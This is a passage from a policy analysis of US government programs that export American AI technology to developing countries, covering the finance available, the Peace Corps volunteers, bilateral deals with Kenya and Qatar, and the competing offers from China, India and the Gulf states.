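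The text of the call supports much, but not all, of this criticism. Commerce sees a stronger case for markets with proven demand, where US support could lead a buyer to choose American technology over that of a country of concern. This favors the contested markets that Winter-Levy and Tawil care about, and it comes close to a test of whether support would make a difference. But it is only a preference, and Commerce can approve a package for any foreign market, so one for South Korea could still qualify. Winter-Levy and Tawil also want Commerce to make applicants name the obstacle holding up a sale, which the call does not require.

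The on-demand route should also ease their concern that pre-set consortia would assemble packages nobody had asked for and put small, specialized companies at a disadvantage. An on-demand group starts with an identified opportunity and does not need partners for all five layers. But the route could increase the risk of unnecessary support, because a company that has already found a buyer may be able to close the deal without help.

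Foreign governments may also worry about becoming dependent on one group of suppliers. Winter-Levy and Tawil see this dependence as an advantage for the United States, because a country that buys every layer from an American consortium is less likely to switch to Chinese vendors later. The same country could find it just as hard to switch to a local company or a cheaper American one. Winter-Levy and Tawil also expect the US government's branding to make some buyers more cautious. France, for example, hosted its national Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud but switched to a domestic provider after years of controversy over whether the US government could access the data.

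Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest that in some cases foreign governments should say what they need before American companies design an offer. The Commerce Department and the US Trade and Development Agency would turn the request into a specification, companies would compete to meet it, and the foreign government would choose the winner. A health ministry would probably get a more suitable system this way than by choosing a preset package. But Winter-Levy and Tawil would use this method sparingly, because officials may misjudge demand or push companies into projects that fail. They acknowledge that the deals that most need government help are also the most likely to be commercially unsustainable.

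They want Commerce to concentrate on large, strategically important countries that might otherwise depend on Chinese AI. Indonesia might fit that description, but Malawi probably would not, so their advice would not necessarily direct more support to the poorest countries. The current rules at least allow a consortium to choose Malawi as its target market, although companies have little reason to do so unless someone can pay for the system.

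## Finance, technical help and bilateral deals for developing countries

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that poorer countries face two extra barriers to using AI, a lack of finance and technical skills. "Developing countries are falling behind developed economies at a fundamental inflection point," he said (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He announced new sources of finance and a corps of technical volunteers to help these countries import American AI.

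### Two meanings of sovereignty

Many governments want "sovereign AI", and Kratsios presented American technology as the way to get it, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* noted. He defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of a country's people. He argued that no country can make every part of an AI system itself, so governments should adopt the best components now while their own companies develop. He also said that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI and that rules should be local.

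This was a softer pitch than Trump's executive order, which aimed for "technological dominance". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned in *America's AI Exports Program* that such language could put off foreign buyers.

Okolo uses sovereignty to mean the capacity to make independent choices about AI, which requires local researchers, auditors and regulators, and less reliance on foreign companies. Okolo accepts that African, Caribbean, Latin American and Pacific countries are far from being able to make their own chips, so the dispute is not about complete self-sufficiency. A ministry that owns a cluster of American servers but employs nobody who can adapt the model running on them would largely meet Kratsios's definition but not Okolo's. A university that rents foreign servers to build its own Swahili model would be closer to Okolo's idea, although it owns no hardware.

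### The World Bank fund and export finance

The Treasury Department is launching a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The White House did not give an amount, eligibility rules or lending terms. Kratsios said the fund would help developing countries import American AI, but the White House did not say in its summary that countries would have to spend the money on American products.

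Treasury's budget request for fiscal year 2027 suggests that the AI fund would start small. The request's summary, *Department of the Treasury International Programs*, does not mention an AI fund. Treasury requested $32.3 million for a general account that can pay into trust funds at international institutions, less than half of the $75 million enacted for 2026. Even if all of that went to the AI fund, it would be slightly less than the $33 million Blinken announced in 2024. Treasury might also use money from earlier years, and other governments could contribute. Treasury also proposed canceling $197 million for the African Development Fund, which supports the continent's poorer countries on easy terms.

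The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) has far more capacity. The law allows it up to $135 billion in outstanding loans, and it was using about $34.1 billion of that in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. That month the bank launched ExportAI, since renamed ExportSI, which EXIM (2026) said would unlock "potentially billions in financing". EXIM did not say how much would go to developing countries.

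EXIM designed the program for American exporters. EXIM can lend to a foreign buyer, guarantee a commercial bank's loan or insure a transaction. If Commerce has designated the technology, EXIM asks for less paperwork and counts some foreign-made content when it decides how much to finance. In what appears to be an example on EXIM's website, this increases its support by more than $80 million, or about a third. A ministry could then borrow more of the price.

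EXIM's larger loans may still be expensive. The bank requires a "reasonable assurance of repayment" and does not promise below-market interest rates. The Next Web reported in May that the bank had not disclosed its rates or the length of its loans. A guarantee can reduce what a buyer pays because the lender bears less default risk, but a heavily indebted government may not qualify. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) warned that public debt already leaves many governments little room for costly AI policies.

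Kratsios also listed new AI programs at the DFC, the US Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency that gives grants to selected poorer countries. He did not give their budgets. The day before, the State Department had announced $200 million for AI smartphones in the Indo-Pacific, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

Phone-based AI tools may suit poorer countries better than data centers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that people can use through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, even where electricity and internet access are limited.

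### The Peace Corps volunteers

To address the shortage of skills, the administration created a new branch of the Peace Corps, the agency that sends American volunteers abroad. The agency first called it the Tech Corps (National Peace Corps Association, *Peace Corps Launches Tech Corps Initiative*, 2026) and later the Tech Prosperity Corps. MeriTalk reported a plan for up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years. That would be a large expansion for an agency that had somewhat more than 3,000 volunteers and trainees in January 2025, according to the Peace Corps (2026). The agency's budget for fiscal year 2026 is $410.5 million, and Kratsios announced no additional money for the new branch.

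Volunteers will typically spend 12 to 27 months abroad, including three months of training. To receive them, a country must already host the Peace Corps, buy American AI through the Exports Program and request help, according to the Peace Corps' *American Technology to Power Prosperity*. The Peace Corps pays for the volunteers' housing and living costs, so the help may cost a government little beyond the required purchase.

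In one of the agency's examples, a country buys a system that transcribes patient visits and helps doctors with diagnoses. Volunteers fit it into a hospital's routines, train the staff, develop privacy rules and adapt the system to the local language. Companies can leave this kind of training out of their packages.

Peace Corps volunteers may also advise governments on what to buy. That could create a conflict of interest, because staff at partner companies will mentor them and the Peace Corps suggests AI developers as possible future employers. In *The Trump administration wants Peace Corps volunteers to promote AI tech companies*, Cravens (2026) called the program "corporate shilling" and asked where its guidelines on ethical AI use were.

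The Peace Corps hoped to send volunteers into the field as early as fall 2026, after the first sales. Commerce did not designate the first packages until November 16, so the schedule has probably slipped.

### Two ways to finance technology in Africa

In November 2025, the State Department announced up to $150 million for Zipline, a California company that uses drones and AI to deliver medical supplies. According to Okolo, the money depends on African governments signing $400 million in contracts.

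In December 2024, in the last weeks of Biden's term, the DFC bought shares in Cassava Technologies, an African company that runs data centers and networks. Okolo attributes a $90 million investment to the DFC "alongside Google and Finnfund", a Finnish development investor. It is unclear whether the $90 million came from the DFC alone or from all three investors. The US government also has a $300 million investment in Cassava's subsidiary Africa Data Centres.

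Zipline's terms protect American taxpayers because the company gets the full amount only if governments sign up for its service. They also test whether health ministries will budget for deliveries, which matters if the service is to outlast American support. But the condition favors governments that can afford to sign. Okolo doubts that African countries can commit $400 million when debt already limits their spending on health care.

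The DFC could invest in Cassava without waiting for governments to place orders. It shares the risk of too little demand and could lose its money if the company fails. If the company succeeds, African engineers gain experience running data centers, and more of the income may stay on the continent. Okolo wants the US to make more investments of this kind.

Cassava's customers still have to pay, so a university without a computing budget gains little directly. The company also uses Nvidia's technology and now has American and Finnish shareholders, so African control is only partial. The two deals also serve different needs, since a data center in the capital can't deliver blood to a rural clinic that has run out.

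### Kenya and Qatar

Kenya has attracted many proposals but fewer results. Munga recommends a US-Kenya technology prosperity deal, an agreement on technology cooperation, but so far the two governments have not signed one. By June 2026 the administration had such deals with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, all rich countries. Munga argues that Kenya would be a good place to start in Africa. It is one of the "swing states", along with Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, that could build on either American or Chinese AI.

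Microsoft's planned $1 billion data center in Kenya was due to open in May 2026, but construction had not begun by January, according to Okolo, citing the news outlet Semafor. With only four months left, Microsoft almost certainly missed the date. Semafor observed that government contracts alone do not justify an investment of this size for a publicly listed company. The main obstacle is probably a lack of paying customers among businesses and public bodies, rather than export controls.

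Qatar had plenty of money for AI chips but needed US approval to buy them. In the November 2026 agreement, the Commerce Department promised to authorize chip exports worth at least twenty times the planned cost of Microsoft's Kenyan project. The agreement sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. Commerce linked the deal to a May 2025 economic partnership that includes investment in the United States and that it values at $1.2 trillion or more, a scale Kenya cannot come close to matching.

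Even Qatar gets only part of the control that Kratsios described, since up to two-thirds of the chips are for data centers run by American companies.

### Clients or partners

Okolo's main objection to the Trump administration's approach is that it sells technology without building the skills and institutions needed to use it well. In *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar similarly warned that exporting prepackaged systems could mean treating countries "as clients rather than economic partners". Omaar wants the export effort to succeed and thinks governments will commit to American technology only if it helps them develop their own industries. The World Bank also concluded that importing AI tools is not enough, because countries have to adapt them to local languages, institutions and data.

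The administration says buyers will be in control. Kratsios said of infrastructure from American companies, "They build it; it's yours." He promised that countries could keep sensitive data within their borders and train open-source models on local languages. He also rejected vendor lock-in and said the National Champions Initiative would let countries develop their own AI companies while using American technology.

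This answer is strongest for a government that buys its own servers and runs an open-weight model. That government can keep its data at home and continue using the model if relations with Washington deteriorate, at least until the hardware wears out. The answer is weaker for a government that rents cloud services through the Exports Program, because the provider could still cut off service even if encryption stops it from reading a hospital's records.

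According to Omaar, many governments fear that a political dispute could cut them off from American AI overnight. They had more reason to worry in 2026, when the Commerce Department briefly moved to bar foreign nationals from two frontier AI systems before restoring access at the end of June, according to *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*. The essay argues that Washington can take back sovereignty it offers on American terms.

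Omaar proposes binding agreements that guarantee continued access, which Kratsios did not offer in New Delhi. The Institute for Progress suggests giving buyers hardware and software to test American models themselves. That would help a government check a seller's claims but would not protect it from losing access.

### What China, India and the Gulf states offer

China can make large projects easier to finance. Its state policy banks lend foreign governments the money for an entire project on below-market terms, and Chinese companies then build it, according to Omaar. US agencies more often guarantee, insure or co-finance a project, which leaves more of the commercial risk with the company.

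Kenya has already used the Chinese model at Konza Technopolis, a government-led smart city project. Chinese loans financed the work, and Huawei built a national data center and a communications network, supplied public safety and traffic systems, and trained local workers. But Kenya has to repay the loans and may find it hard to replace Huawei.

Beijing has also made broader promises. In 2024 it pledged $50 billion to Africa, including 20 digital infrastructure projects and a center for technology cooperation, according to Munga, though only part of that is for AI. The *Express Tribune* essay reported that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which has 29 founding countries, and promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years. The Tech Prosperity Corps plans to send up to 5,000 volunteers, but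 a seminar place is probably a much smaller commitment than a volunteer who stays for a year or more.

Countries can use Chinese open-weight models without any government agreement. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (2026) pointed out that the models require no American export license and can run on existing infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warned that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese AI could become the default in much of the Global South. Okolo wrote in January 2026 that African researchers were increasingly using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek because they cost less than American ones.

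Dhanani (2026) noted in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India and the Gulf states give governments further options. India has joined Italy and Kenya in a partnership to expand the use of AI in Africa and elsewhere, and the United Arab Emirates has announced $1 billion for African startups, according to Munga.

The Gulf states may also bring American technology to poorer countries. The Middle East Institute sees the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as possible "backends" for AI in Asia and Africa. A Kenyan company could rent American chips in a Gulf data center without waiting for a data center in Kenya, although much of the revenue would go to the Gulf.

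Many governments prefer to work with several suppliers. Kenya has Huawei's data center at Konza, Microsoft's plans and the partnership with India and Italy. Malaysia has expressed interest in working on AI with both the United States and China. Competing offers let governments ask for training or better loan terms, and Omaar thinks countries in the Global South are well aware of this leverage. To keep that leverage, they need systems that work with more than one provider, as the World Bank recommends.

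But Washington has leverage too. Okolo reports that Malaysia tightened its controls on chip smuggling to China, and that Eswatini and Rwanda agreed to accept people deported from the United States, as these governments tried to avoid American economic and immigration restrictions. Countries with small markets are also less likely to receive competing offers. For them, free models and cheap phone-based tools may be more useful than a choice between Chinese and American data centers.
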